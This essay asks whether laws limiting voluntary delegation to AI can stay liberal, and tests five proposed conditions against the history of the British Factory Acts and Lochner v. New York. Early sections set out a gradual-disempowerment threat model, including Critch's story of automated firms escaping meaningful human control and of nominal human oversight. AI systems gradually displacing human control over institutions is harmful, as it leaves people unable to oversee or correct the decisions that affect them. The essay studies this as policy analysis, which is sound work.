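# Can Liberal Societies Restrict Voluntary Delegation to AI Without Becoming Authoritarian?

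## What the question means and how to judge a restriction

Companies, public bodies and individuals are handing a growing share of their work and decisions to AI systems. They usually do so voluntarily, because the systems are fast and cheap and an organisation that holds back may lose business to one that does not. Some researchers fear that these separate choices could together deprive people of influence over their economies and governments, which raises the question of whether the law should limit such delegation. Legal limits pose a difficulty for a liberal society, which normally leaves adults and firms free to choose their own tools.

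The managers of an imaginary mid-sized insurer, which covers factories and warehouses, want experienced underwriters to keep deciding which risks to cover and at what price. Their rivals have moved faster, as some real insurers have. Zurich's British arm cut processing times in commercial underwriting by 78% in less than two years, according to O'Hanlon's *Zurich cuts commercial underwriting time by 78% with AI* (2026). PYMNTS's *First Internet Bank Bets AI Means More Loans, Not Fewer People* (2026) describes a similar change at an Indiana bank, where AI agents (programs that carry out a chain of steps with little supervision) cut the compliance review of a small-business loan from between eight and ten hours to less than one. Both figures measure speed, and a person can still make the final decision in a faster process. But in the imagined case, brokers with impatient clients start sending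 their business elsewhere, and after two bad years the managers let an AI system accept, refuse and price the risks.

That is voluntary delegation, which means handing a task or decision to an AI system without being ordered to, even if reluctantly. These managers acted with regret, while others delegate gladly. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reported a survey of 5,002 American office workers who use AI. In it, 32.8% of executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of staff who manage no one. The survey measured stated trust, not whether executives follow AI advice on decisions that matter, but it is still evidence against the view that every firm automates reluctantly.

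It is hard to establish how many firms feel pushed to adopt AI. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify 9,821 annual reports of UK listed companies. Strategic or competitive risk from AI appeared in 1.7% of the reports from 2020 and 27.4% of those from 2025. The category includes the fear of adopting AI too late, but also other worries such as shrinking margins. Much of the wording is also generic. Some AI risk was mentioned in 41.2% of the 2025 reports, but only 4.3% described one in substantive terms. In the United States, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) found that 43% of public companies named AI among their risks for 2024, up from 4% for 2020, with legal and competitive risks the most common. Companies now disclose these worries more often, but the disclosures don't establish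 how many decisions the worries drive.

The insurer's managers might try a compromise in which the system decides and an underwriter approves. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that effective oversight can be expensive and undermines the main attraction of agents, their ability to work on their own. An underwriter with four minutes for each file will approve nearly everything. This is nominal oversight, meaning formal human approval that does not change outcomes.

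The insurer's choice also affects people who had no part in it, such as the factory owner whom the system refuses. Institutional delegation is delegation by a company, court, agency or other organisation whose decisions bind or affect other people. Andrew Sorota's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* describes a case in the Netherlands, where the government used automated systems to track welfare benefits. More than 20,000 families faced false accusations of fraud, and the affair helped to bring down the government in 2021. Sorota writes that in such offices a recommendation becomes the default and then the rule, and that the official who could overrule it seldom does. Personal delegation is delegation by individuals over their own affairs. The factory owner who asks a chatbot which policy to buy is delegating in this sense, and so is someone who reads only the AI summary above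 a page of search results.

Suppose the managers of every insurer in the market would rather have people make the decisions. Each firm still gains by automating, because it takes customers from the others if they hold back and avoids losing its own if they don't. So all of them automate, none gains an advantage over the rest, and they lose the human judgment they all valued. This is a collective trap, a situation in which each person gains by a choice whatever the others do, yet all are worse off when all make it. The definition requires that all be worse off because competition always hurts firms that fall behind. If customers get quicker and cheaper cover and nobody misses having people decide, the slow firms have lost business to competitors, but there is no collective trap.

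*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes a trap in which the loss is financial. A firm that replaces staff with AI keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the loss when the dismissed workers spend less, because that loss is spread over every firm that sells to them. Managers automate too much even when they foresee this. Promising one another to hold back does not help, since each firm does best by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs. The result is theoretical and has limits. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and hold back accordingly, and the trap disappears if dismissed workers fully replace their lost income.

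Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state through many separate handovers to AI rather than a sudden takeover. Researchers who warn of it argue that institutions have served people partly because they depended on people's participation, and that each handover reduces this dependence.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) gives an early story of how this might happen. Companies adopt software that does the work of managers, those that refuse fall behind, and eventually even the boards of the automated companies cannot tell whether the companies still serve humanity. Critch retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and again with banks that automate to keep up, and the ending is the same. In Critch's view, competitive pressure drives the process no matter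 who moves first, so persuading a single firm to abstain achieves little. The story is not evidence that this will happen, and a market full of automated insurers would fall far short of making the public powerless.

### Three charges against a restriction

Suppose a parliament responds with a law that lets an insurer refuse to cover a business only if a human underwriter has made the decision. Opponents might call the law paternalistic, illiberal or authoritarian, often using the words together even though they mean different things.

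A law is paternalistic if it overrides people for their own good. The insurance law would be paternalistic if parliament passed it to stop underwriters from losing their skills, but not if parliament passed the same text to protect the factory owners who apply for cover.

A law is illiberal if it burdens a basic liberty without adequate reason, and how strong the reason must be depends on the liberty. Lord Reed (2026), in *What judges talk about when they talk about proportionality*, a lecture he gave as President of the UK Supreme Court, explained how the European Convention on Human Rights handles this. States may interfere with rights such as private life and free expression only where the interference is "prescribed by law" and "necessary in a democratic society". The European Court of Human Rights gives governments wide room on economic policy and much less on measures that restrict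 political debate. A government would therefore have more room to regulate insurance applications than to stop people from asking a chatbot about an election.

Authoritarian rule is different because rulers escape elections, courts and open opposition. One law about insurance cannot bring that about. A democracy can pass an illiberal law and repeal it after the next change of government.

An illiberal law can, however, make authoritarian rule easier to establish. Suppose that parliament goes further and forbids individuals to let AI make important decisions for them. Inspectors can't tell from outside whether a woman chose her own pension plan, so they demand access to her exchanges with AI systems. The government can use the same access to monitor journalists and opposition candidates. Ministers grant exemptions, and companies that depend on them become reluctant to fund the government's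 critics. If the government then bans speech that encourages evasion, it can silence people who would campaign for repeal. Elections still take place, but the opposition is under surveillance, short of money and unable to make part of its case. None of these steps has to follow from the one before. Independent courts can stop the process, and so can voters if they remove the government early enough.

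The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *Principles of Political Economy* that every new function adds to a government's power, through indirect influence even more than through formal authority. He did not think elections solved this problem, because delegates of a majority take arbitrary power as readily as any oligarchy when they expect popular support. Much also depends on who holds the power. Reed's lecture gives the modern example of anti-terrorism laws, which Russian and Turkish authorities have used to suppress political dissent, while France and Germany have used similar laws to prevent the encouragement of terrorism. The wording of a statute is therefore poor evidence of whether a country is becoming authoritarian.

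Leaving delegation unrestricted carries a political risk too. Mill thought that the only security against "political slavery" was the spread of intelligence, activity and public spirit among the governed, and that people acquire these by running their own affairs. Sorota similarly warns that people who let AI make small decisions will struggle to take back the large ones. But Mill used his argument to oppose government interference. Justifying a law that makes people decide for themselves takes a further argument, which is not in Mill's text.

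### The five conditions

A restriction on delegation is compatible with a liberal society if it meets five conditions:

1. An elected legislature made the rule and can repeal it.
2. The rule is general and public, and independent courts can review it.
3. It protects other people, or gives effect to what the people it binds want.
4. No milder means would do.
5. The authorities can enforce it without general surveillance or limits on speech.

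The list is a synthesis, and no court applies it as a whole. The first two conditions combine the rule of law, under which governments act through known, general rules that judges can hold them to, with the democratic demand that voters can undo what their representatives did. The Convention's phrase "prescribed by law" captures part of the rule-of-law ideal, and judges consider it before they ask whether an interference was reasonable. If the interference lacks a proper legal basis, it fails at that first step. General rules are also harder to misuse, since a government can target one awkward insurer much more easily through a licence that a minister grants case by case than through a rule for all insurers.

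The third condition starts from the harm principle, the idea that the law may restrain people to prevent harm to others but not merely for their own good. Mill kept the law out of adults' conduct that does not affect the interests of other people. Even when conduct does affect others, he put the burden of proof on those who defend a prohibition, and he would not accept a "merely constructive or presumptive injury" as grounds for one.

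Mill's standard is hard to meet for anyone who wants to limit AI. The factory owner whom a faulty system refuses has suffered an identifiable injury. Gradual disempowerment is a forecast, and one person's use of a chatbot contributes almost nothing to it, so a ban on personal delegation would rest on the kind of injury Mill distrusted. But Mill also wrote that some acts people do purely for their own benefit have consequences "extending indefinitely beyond them, to interests of the nation or of posterity", and that only society as a whole can provide for those consequences. His example was the founding of colonies. People who accept the harm principle can reasonably disagree about whether millions of small delegations belong in the same class.

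The other half of the third condition also comes from Mill, who argued that workers who all want shorter hours may need a law to get them. Insurers in a collective trap might want a similar law, but we would need evidence that they do, and Peck's figures suggest that a sizeable minority of executives would vote against it.

The fifth condition has the least precedent as a separate requirement. Under the Convention, surveillance is a further interference with private life and needs its own justification. The condition still deserves its own place on the list because an illiberal law can most easily damage an opposition through monitoring and censorship, and because so much delegation happens on a private screen. An inspector can check an insurer's decisions from the insurer's files, but checking the factory owner's decisions requires reading the factory owner's messages.

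### The proportionality test

The fourth condition comes from proportionality, the standard many courts use to decide whether a limit on a right is acceptable. Reed traces it to German administrative law, from which the European Union's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights adopted it. According to the judgment in *Dalston Projects Ltd v Secretary of State for Transport*, the four-step version that British judges use goes back to the Supreme Court of Canada's 1986 decision in *R v Oakes*. The UK Supreme Court adopted that version in *Bank Mellat* in 2013 and applied it again in 2025, when Eugene Shvidler, a businessman under British sanctions, argued that the sanctions violated his rights to family life and property. UK Human Rights Blog's *Supreme Court upholds sanctions on Eugene Shvidler and Dalston Projects* (2025) lists the steps, which are easiest to follow when applied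 to the insurance law.

The court first asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right. Protecting businesses from arbitrary refusals could plausibly qualify. The court then asks whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim. The law could fail at this second step, because a compulsory signature protects no one if underwriters sign whatever the system proposes.

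At the third step, the court considers whether a less intrusive measure would have achieved the law's aim. Parliament could require insurers to give reasons for a refusal, or to have a person review it when the applicant asks. Mill distinguished commands backed by penalties from help that leaves people free. A state could offer such help by publishing how often each insurer's system makes mistakes, or by setting up a public insurer with human underwriters alongside the private ones. Taxpayers would have no choice about paying for this help, as Mill conceded of all such schemes. A milder alternative defeats the law only if it would achieve the aim without unacceptable compromise.

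The last step is to weigh the rights of the individual against the interest of the community and decide whether the measure strikes a fair balance. A law can pass the first three steps and fail this one, because the only means that works may burden individuals more than the aim justifies. The fourth condition, as worded, covers only the third step, so anyone who applies it to a real restriction has to consider the balance as well.

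Judges disagree about how rigorously to apply these questions. In the Shvidler case, the majority upheld the sanctions, while Lord Leggatt dissented and took a very different view of the judicial role, as Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court's judgment in Shvidler* (2025) recounts. Courts also tend to defer to governments on economic policy, so a rule on business automation could well survive in court without being good or even particularly liberal. Legislators can't defer to someone else in this way, so they must answer the four questions themselves.

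## British factory hours and Mill's case for a binding rule, 1802–1859

Britain's Parliament faced similar questions when it began to limit working hours in textile mills. Mill owners competed by running their machines longer, and many of the workers tending them were children. Parliament passed its first factory law in 1802 but took nearly fifty years to find a limit that inspectors could enforce.

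Charles Turner Thackrah, a surgeon in Leeds, described in 1831 how the working day had grown. One large manufacturer with many orders to fill asked his workers to come back from dinner five minutes early. Other mills did the same, and five minutes became ten. Owners then found that workers could eat breakfast while they worked. Each saving let a mill sell more cheaply, so its rivals had to follow, until no master could send his workers home earlier without losing money. Hutchins and Harrison (1911), in *A History of Factory Legislation*, quote Thackrah's conclusion that only a law could put this right. He believed the masters he had met were humane and would accept any practical reform. If he was right, competition kept each of them from making alone a change they would have accepted as a group.

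### Laws without inspectors

The 1802 Act protected apprentices in cotton and other mills. It required local magistrates to appoint two visitors each year who had no connection with the mills and could enter them at any time. Innes, in *Origins of the Factory Acts*, finds that magistrates in many counties did so at first, but that appointments declined and the visitors rarely reported. Mill owners increasingly failed to register with the magistrates. Sir Robert Peel, the Act's chief promoter, was one of the few who kept registering. Innes adds that the Act still mattered as a precedent, because later reformers could argue that Parliament had already accepted responsibility for factory conditions.

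Robert Owen, who ran a large cotton mill in Scotland, tried persuasion. He had shortened the day at his own mill and told a parliamentary committee that he expected the yarn to cost no more by the end of the year. But when he asked a meeting of Glasgow manufacturers to support two requests to the government, they cheered the one for lower cotton duties and rejected the one for shorter hours. Owen then drafted a bill that provided for paid inspectors. The Act Parliament passed in 1819 barred children under nine from cotton mills and limited those under sixteen to twelve hours a day, but it left enforcement to magistrates.

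Informers could claim half of any fine. But outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only the workers could inform. Witnesses told a committee in 1832 that a worker who did so would find no other job in the district. Many workers also had a stake in the long hours. In seventy Lancashire mills, adult workers rather than the owners employed about half of the people under eighteen, and a spinner who sent his young assistants home produced less yarn. A royal commission concluded in 1833 that the existing law was "almost entirely inoperative".

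### Four inspectors

Some manufacturers themselves proposed appointing officials to visit the mills regularly. Parliament adopted the idea in the Factories Act 1833. The Act barred children under nine from most textile mills. It limited those under thirteen to 48 hours a week, after a transition period, and everyone else under eighteen to 69 hours a week and twelve a day. It did not limit adults' hours. The Crown was to appoint four inspectors, who could enter any mill while it was running and question anyone there under oath. They could also make regulations and try offenders themselves, and almost nobody they convicted could appeal.

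The penalties were weak by comparison. Fines ran from £1 to £20, but an inspector or magistrate who thought an offence was neither wilful nor grossly negligent could reduce the fine below £1 or waive it. An owner could be fined only once a day for each kind of offence, so overworking fifty children cost no more than overworking one.

The inspectors also lacked staff. Cawood (2020) reports in *Corruption and the Public Service Ethos in Mid-Victorian Administration* that each inspector earned £1,000 a year and at first paid for his own travel and lodging. Leonard Horner, who became the inspector for Lancashire, had five deputies by the end of 1836. One was slow to account for fines he had collected, and another appeared to be pocketing them. Until 1844, deputies could not enter the rooms where manufacturing took place. The inspectorate's budget more than doubled from 1834 to the mid-1840s and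 reached £11,614 in 1847.

Inspectors often could not tell how old a child was. England had no compulsory registration of births until 1837, so the Act relied on a surgeon's certificate that the child looked as strong as an ordinary nine-year-old. Cow-doctors and dentists signed some of these certificates. A boy in Glasgow went from doctor to doctor collecting certificates and sold them for a shilling or two. Nobody outside a mill could see how long a child had worked during the day. Horner told a committee in 1840 that illegal night work was easier to detect because competitors could see the lights in a mill's windows.

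The inspectors' reports for 1835 nevertheless showed that one mill owner in eleven had been convicted of an offence. Jeans, in *Factory Act Legislation* (1892), takes this figure from a speech by Lord Ashley, who led the parliamentary campaign for shorter hours. Ashley thought the proportion would have been much higher if local magistrates had not defied the law. Horner was more hopeful in 1840, estimating that nine-tenths of mills kept to the twelve-hour limit for young people. Both could be right, since an owner could respect that limit and still break the rules on younger children or certificates.

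A conviction often cost very little. Around Rochdale the usual fine was known as the "sovereign remedy", a pun on the name of the one-pound coin. In 1837 Horner prosecuted the Ashworths of Bolton, who were well regarded as employers and moved in the same circles as he did. The owners sat beside the four magistrates in court. The magistrates dismissed three charges on technical grounds, convicted the firm on three others, and imposed the minimum fine of 60 shillings plus 51 shillings in costs. Cawood notes that it was cheaper to pay such fines than to stop employing children. Horner prosecuted the firm again in 1840 and produced a letter in which Henry Ashworth admitted the offence. The magistrates acquitted the firm and fined the child's father 20 shillings.

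Economic historians disagree about how to judge this record. A. E. Peacock argued in 1984 that the inspectors had prosecuted successfully. Bartrip (1985), in *Success or failure?*, disputed this, and Nardinelli (1985), in *The Successful Prosecution of the Factory Acts*, suggested an explanation for the success. Peacock (1985), in *Factory Act Prosecutions*, replied by asking whether the dispute hid a consensus. A high conviction rate would not prove that the law worked, because inspectors chose which cases to bring and could win most of them by avoiding the difficult ones. A conviction that cost the owner a pound would also deter few others.

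Scholars also disagree about who gained from the law. Jane Takes on History's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and Child Labor* (2020) summarises the economist Howard Marvel's 1977 argument that the largest textile manufacturers promoted the 1833 Act for their own benefit. There is some support for this in the 1833 commissioners' remark that the manufacturers who asked for inspectors were chiefly those who wanted other mills held to their own hours. But humane owners in a collective trap would have asked for the same thing, so we cannot tell from the request alone whether they wanted to protect children or to hurt smaller rivals. Hutchins and Harrison point to evidence from less secure masters who would gladly have worked shorter hours if their neighbours had let them. That supports the idea of a trap, although Marvel could still be right about the most influential owners.

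Nardinelli has also argued elsewhere that child labour in textiles was declining before 1833 because of new machinery and rising family incomes. But some machinery increased the need for children. Harbor, in *Why was legislation to improve factory conditions enacted between 1833 and 1850*, notes that a spinner using the automatic mule of the 1820s needed up to nine children, compared with one or two before. The Act also seems to have changed whom the mills hired. A parliamentary committee heard in 1837–38 that children old enough to work a full day were in such demand that their weekly wages had risen from 2s 2d to 4s 8d. This testimony covers only a few years and does not show how much the law contributed to the long decline in child labour.

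### Relays of workers and the Act of 1850

The 1833 Act limited how many hours a young person could work but let those hours fall anywhere between 5.30 in the morning and 8.30 at night. An owner could therefore run his machines for the whole fifteen hours by sending young workers out at different times and calling them back later. An inspector who asked about a missing boy would hear that he was at dinner, and had no practical way to work out how long the boy had worked.

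An Act of 1844 tried to stop this by counting everyone's hours from when the first child or young person started work in the morning. It also brought women under the twelve-hour limit. The Ten Hours Act of 1847 reduced the limit for women and young people to ten hours from May 1848, but left the fifteen-hour window in place. Few owners wanted long hours while trade was poor, but when it recovered in 1849 the relays spread. Horner counted 114 mills in his district that used them, generally from 6 a.m. to 7.30 p.m. A correspondent told Ashley about a factory with 335 women and young people on relays, some of whom lived two miles away and could do nothing useful with an hour off.

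The inspectors considered relays illegal and the government's lawyers agreed, but many magistrates did not. In August 1848 the Home Secretary advised the inspectors to leave relays alone unless they had reason to suspect actual overwork. The English inspectors answered that he had no power to suspend the law and went on prosecuting, while their Scottish colleague, James Stuart, thought them too severe. Horner complained in 1849 that magistrates had supported him in only one of seven cases. Owners who kept to ten hours complained too, because weak enforcement had put them back in the position Thackrah had described, unable to compete with neighbours who ran their mills for thirteen.

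Horner took a test case, *Ryder v Mills*, to the Court of Exchequer. In 1850 the judge, Baron Parke, said that the court "strongly conjectured" that Parliament had meant to forbid relays, but found the wording of the 1844 Act too weak to do so. One manager wrote, "If there were twenty inspectors we could defy them all, if relays were allowed."

Parliament changed the law within months. Under the Act of 1850, women and young people could work only between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., or between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., with an hour and a half for meals. This allowed a working day of ten and a half hours, half an hour more than the limit set in 1847. But the fixed day made offences much easier to prove, because inspectors only had to find a young person at a machine after closing time and no longer had to reconstruct anyone's hours. Parliament extended the fixed day to children in 1853. Men could rarely keep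 a mill running alone, so their day shortened too. Jeans dates effective factory legislation from 1850. But fines stayed low. In records from 1862 in The National Archives' *Reports of Inspectors of Factories*, a mill owner near Bridgend paid £1, plus £1 in costs, for employing three young people after 6 p.m.

### The mill owners' case and Macaulay's reply

Opponents of the Acts relied mostly on economics. The economist Nassau Senior supplied their most famous calculation in 1837. He imagined a mill with £100,000 of capital, £80,000 in the building and machinery and £20,000 in materials and wages, that sold £115,000 of goods a year. The legal week averaged eleven and a half hours a day, or twenty-three half-hours, so each half-hour accounted for £5,000 of annual sales. Senior reckoned that the first twenty half-hours replaced the capital, the next one paid for wear and tear, and only the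 last two produced the £10,000 of net profit. He concluded that cutting the day by an hour would eliminate the profit.

Critics in the press found the mistakes when an MP used the calculation in 1844. Senior's wording implied that an owner had to recover the entire cost of his mill every year, although mills last much longer. He also assumed that a mill producing less yarn would need to buy as much cotton as before.

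Some opponents appealed to freedom as well. Thomas Milner Gibson said that a ten-hour law would interfere with workers' only property, their labour. John Roebuck asked the Commons in 1844 to rule out any interference with adults' contracts about hours, and denied the reports of misery in the mills. Yet in 1838 he had written to his wife that a Glasgow cotton mill full of young women had frozen his blood and nearly made him faint. By 1860 he had retracted his opposition. Hutchins and Harrison cite this and other reversals as evidence that few politicians held a firm principle about state interference, and that most objected only to the measure in front of them.

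The historian and MP Thomas Babington Macaulay answered these arguments in his May 1846 *Speech on the Ten-hours Bill*. He accepted that trade should be free where only money was at stake, but held that the state could regulate contracts that affected public health or morality. He argued that twelve hours a day in a mill damaged a thirteen-year-old's health and left no time for school. He also compared the children to wealthy minors, whom the law already prevented from signing away their estates. The children's only inheritance, he said, was a healthy mind and body, and Parliament should keep them from wasting it before they knew its value.

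One opponent had argued that workers would adopt shorter hours without a law if shorter hours were good for them. Macaulay replied with the example of Sunday closing. He guessed that London's shopkeepers favoured it by a hundred to one, yet without a law the few who opened "would soon force the majority to do the same". He also pointed out that Parliament had heard the same warnings about wages before it cut the day from fifteen hours to twelve, and that wages had not fallen. He added that this disproved only the claim that every cut must reduce wages, and did not prove that the next cut would be harmless.

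Macaulay's appeal to morality would be hard to accept under the third of the five conditions. He defended the ban on lotteries, for example, because gambling encouraged bad habits of mind, which is a reason to override people's choices for their own good. His argument for Sunday closing is different because the law gives most shopkeepers what they want. Macaulay nevertheless said he was not prepared to vote for a direct limit on adults' working hours.

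### Mill's nine hours

Mill worked out the same idea more carefully in his *Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848. Suppose, he wrote, that factory workers would be better off with a nine-hour day than a ten-hour one, because they would earn as much or nearly as much, and that they were convinced of this. They would still not get the shorter day by acting separately, since a man who refused the tenth hour on his own would lose either his job or a tenth of his wages.

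A promise among all the workers to stop at nine hours would also fail, unless public opinion enforced it as rigorously as a law. If nearly everyone kept the promise, those who worked a tenth hour would receive ten hours' wages for nine hours' work, "and an hour's wages besides". Each worker could therefore gain more by breaking the promise as more people kept it. The table uses an invented wage of ten pence for a ten-hour day.

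| | The others work nine hours | The others work ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| **He works nine hours** | 10 pence | 9 pence, or no job |
| **He works ten hours** | about 11 pence | 10 pence |

The tenth hour earns a worker roughly a penny whatever the others do. If all the workers prefer the penny to the free hour, all will work ten hours and earn the same ten pence they could have had for nine. This result depends on Mill's assumption that the daily wage would still be ten pence if everyone stopped at nine hours. If employers paid only nine pence, these workers would prefer the longer day, and a law against it would make them worse off.

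Mill did not want a law if custom could shorten the working day. He thought the best outcome would be for most people in a trade to work nine hours by custom, with anyone who wanted to work ten free to do so. But he expected this arrangement to fail. So many workers would choose the extra hour on the improved terms that others would have to follow, and eventually all would work long hours for no more than their old wages. (The economist Thomas Schelling later built a formal model of such situations.) The workers might then need a binding rule, which would turn their agreement into "an engagement under penalty".

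On this view, a law could carry out people's own judgment of their interests instead of overruling it. Mill thought land in new colonies raised the same problem. All settlers would gain if each took only as much land as he could farm, because there would then be labourers for hire. But no settler would gain by holding back while his neighbours claimed a thousand acres each. Mill said that laws against theft exist for a similar reason.

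Mill presented the nine-hour day only as an illustration. He said that nobody in Britain had ever demanded such a law and that he would certainly not recommend one in the circumstances of the time. The Factory Acts did not directly limit men's hours, so a general nine-hour law would have been new. But there was more demand for shorter adult hours than his remark suggests. Harbor quotes a resolution from an 1831 public meeting in Leeds that a law restricting hours would bring many more adult men into employment, and concludes that the campaign for children was partly a campaign about the adult working day.

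Two sections earlier, Mill made a separate exception for promises that cannot be undone. We normally assume that people know their own interests because they learn from experience and can change course. That assumption fails when someone signs a contract for life, perhaps when young, and later finds it was a mistake. Mill wanted the law to refuse some of these contracts and to let an impartial authority release people from others, and he thought this applied above all to marriage. In *On Liberty* (1859) he turned to the most extreme case, a contract by which a person sells himself into slavery, and held that the law should not enforce it. He argued that the principle of freedom cannot require that a person be "free not to be free", because the sale gives up all later use of his freedom.

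The exception for irrevocable promises covers much less than voluntary delegation in general. It does not apply to an insurer that can stop using an AI system next year. But an insurer that has dismissed every underwriter who could take the work back may have come close to making an irrevocable promise, even if no contract binds it.

Mill also objected to a central feature of the Acts, their limits on women's work. He supported limits for children, whose freedom of contract he called another word for "freedom of coercion". But he thought it indefensible to put women in the same category, since they were as capable as men of managing their own affairs. If husbands controlled their wives' earnings, he argued, Parliament should change the law of marriage. Restricting women's factory work would close off the only kind of labouring job in which he believed they were not treated as slaves and drudges.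 Horner took the opposite view in 1843, arguing that women were "much less free agents" than men and physically less able to bear long hours.

### The Acts and the five conditions

The Acts meet the first condition only in part. Parliament passed them, could repeal them, and amended them repeatedly. But no woman and few factory workers could vote for its members, so the people whose hours the law restricted had little say in it. Jeans adds that many Tories supported the Ten Hours Act as revenge on manufacturers for the repeal of the Corn Laws, the tariffs on imported grain.

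The second condition requires general, public rules and independent courts. Owners had to display a summary of the 1833 Act in their mills, so the rules were public. The inspectors' powers were a serious fault, however, because the same man could write a regulation, prosecute an owner for breaking it and decide the case. In 1844 Parliament removed the inspectors' powers to make regulations and try cases. *Ryder v Mills* later showed that a court could rule against the inspectors and the government's own lawyers, and ministers accepted the result and went back to Parliament. The local magistrates were the least independent, which benefited the mill owners.

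The limits for children easily satisfy the third condition, because they protected people who could not protect themselves from parents and employers. After the Ten Hours Act passed, Horner questioned 10,270 men, and about 70% preferred a ten-hour day even if it meant lower wages. That is a stronger preference than Mill had assumed, although the men were answering an official who enforced the Act. Employers had collected petitions for repeal, but the petitioners later testified that they had signed under threat of dismissal. The case for restricting women is the weakest, because it rested largely on the belief that they could not decide for themselves, and Horner's survey of men is not evidence of what women wanted.

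The history provides good evidence on the fourth condition, that no milder means would do. Parliament first tried local visitors, rewards for informers, and limits on working hours without set start and finish times. It prescribed when the working day must begin and end only after owners had evaded each of these measures. For women, if Mill was right, equal rights over property and earnings would have been a milder remedy, and Parliament had not tried it. The question of balance is harder to settle. Owners predicted ruin and lost some freedom to run their businesses, but J. T. Ward, a historian of the factory movement, judged that the 60-hour week "greatly benefited thousands of workers".

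The Acts also meet the fifth condition. Inspectors could enter mills by day or night, which was intrusive, but they inspected workplaces and not private life. Opponents remained free to organise. In 1855 mill owners formed a national association with Henry Ashworth as president, published a pamphlet against "meddling legislation" and petitioned for Horner's removal. The government reprimanded him for provoking them but kept him in his post until he retired in 1859. Because inspectors stayed out of homes, the law hardly reached people who worked there. Witnesses had told Peel's committee decades earlier that children in weavers' cellars worked up to sixteen hours on some days, in worse air than in any factory.

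## Working hours and freedom of contract, 1881–1941

The Factory Acts never directly limited the hours of adult men, and in the early nineteenth century most liberals would have opposed a law that did. They favoured complete freedom of contract, the right of adults to make whatever bargains they chose. By 1881 the Liberal Party was supporting laws that limited what employers could agree with their workers. That year the Oxford philosopher Thomas Hill Green argued in *Liberal Legislation and Freedom of Contract*, a lecture to fellow Liberals, that such laws made people freer. Three years later Herbert Spencer, the philosopher whose writings did most to spread the opposite view, warned that such laws were leading Britain into slavery.

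### Green and Spencer

Green defined freedom as the power of all members of society to make the best of themselves, and he valued freedom of contract only as a means to that end. Everyone already agreed that a contract to become another man's slave was void. Green thought some labour contracts were open to the same objection, because labour can't be separated from the person who sells it. Unlike a merchant who sells cloth, a man who sells his labour to an unventilated factory has to go there and breathe the air. Green regarded every injury to a worker's health as a public injury, since it left people with less power to develop themselves and contribute to society.

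This argument holds only if the work damages people's capacities, which is easier to show for bad air than for an eleventh hour in a clean shop. It also needs a limit, because if every injury to health is a public injury, Parliament could forbid a self-employed tailor to sew late into the night. Green did say that the state could not make people morally good and should only maintain the conditions in which they could use their faculties freely, but this limit does not settle how much damage justifies a law.

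Spencer's *The Coming Slavery* (1884) argues that people justify each new regulation by pointing to the last one, and that when a law fails they demand a stricter law instead of repeal. The politicians who first regulated women's and children's work in certain factories did not expect inspectors in every kind of workshop with more than fifty workers. By 1884 Parliament was preparing to regulate shops as well. Spencer also argued that every law added officials, who were organised and shared interests while the public was scattered. In his account, families who hoped for government posts for their sons stopped objecting, and candidates for Parliament competed by making bigger promises.

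Spencer expected the process to end with the state owning the land, the railways and finally all industry. He held that people are slaves to the extent that they are forced to work for the benefit of others, whether the master is one man or a whole society. He did not think elections would protect them, and cited the French Republic, whose elected government he accused of trampling on its citizens. He predicted that war or unrest would then turn the system into a tyranny that inspected people's lives "out-of-doors and in-doors".

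A limit on working hours is not slavery by Spencer's own definition, because it forces nobody to work for anyone, so any danger must come entirely from what the limit leads to. He therefore had to show both that regulation spreads and that voters, courts and legislatures cannot stop or reverse it. He had good evidence that it spreads, including a rise in local public spending in the United Kingdom from £36 million to £63 million in thirteen years. He offered little evidence beyond the example of France that nobody could reverse it.

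### The bakers' ten-hour day

In 1895 New York limited bakery employees to ten hours a day and sixty a week, in an Act that dealt mostly with sanitation. Many bakeries were in tenement cellars, and bakers often slept where they worked. Some worked a hundred hours a week. *Lochner v. New York* (Bernstein, 2005) reports that owners typically paid bakers by the day, so a baker who earned two dollars for twelve hours expected to earn the same for ten. Mill's case for a nine-hour law had also depended on the assumption that daily pay would not fall with hours. The bakers also hoped that shorter days would spread the work among more people.

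The law was as hard to enforce as the early Factory Acts. Police made only eight arrests under it in New York City in 1896, although many bakeries ignored it. Few bakers would sign a statement against an employer who could both dismiss and evict them. In the early years, most complaints came from competing bakeries. In 1898 the bakers' union concluded in its own journal that the law had not shortened hours at all.

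Joseph Lochner, an immigrant from Bavaria who owned a small bakery in Utica, refused to sign a union contract. The union reported him to the factory inspectors, and a court fined him $50 for letting a man named Aman Schmitter work more than sixty hours in a week. An association of bakery owners took up his defence because it wanted a test case. Henry Weismann, who had led the union's campaign for the law limiting bakers' hours, had since opened his own bakery and helped to argue against the limit. Two New York appeal courts upheld the law, by three votes to two and four to three.

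In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down New York's limit on bakers' working hours by five votes to four. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of liberty without "due process of law". Justice Rufus Peckham wrote for the majority that this liberty included the right to buy and sell labour. A state could restrict it only under the police power, its authority to protect public safety, health, morals and welfare. The Court had accepted an eight-hour limit for miners in Utah in 1898, but Peckham noted that mining was unusually dangerous and that Utah had made an exception for emergencies. He thought bakers were as able as other men to look after themselves.

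Peckham worried most about where such laws would stop. Nearly every job affects health a little, so if that were reason enough, a legislature could also limit the hours of bank clerks because their offices got no sun. He accepted the rules on drains and washrooms, which he thought did all the state properly could to protect health in a bakery. He suspected that the real purpose of the hours rule was to regulate the bargain between employers and workers.

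Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for three of the four dissenters, accepted that liberty of contract existed but thought New York had a reasonable case. He quoted medical writers on flour dust, overheated rooms and night work, one of whom wrote that bakers seldom lived past fifty. Harlan said nobody would deny that a state could forbid an eighteen-hour day, so the dispute was about where to draw the line. He thought judges should leave that decision to the legislature when honest people disagreed.

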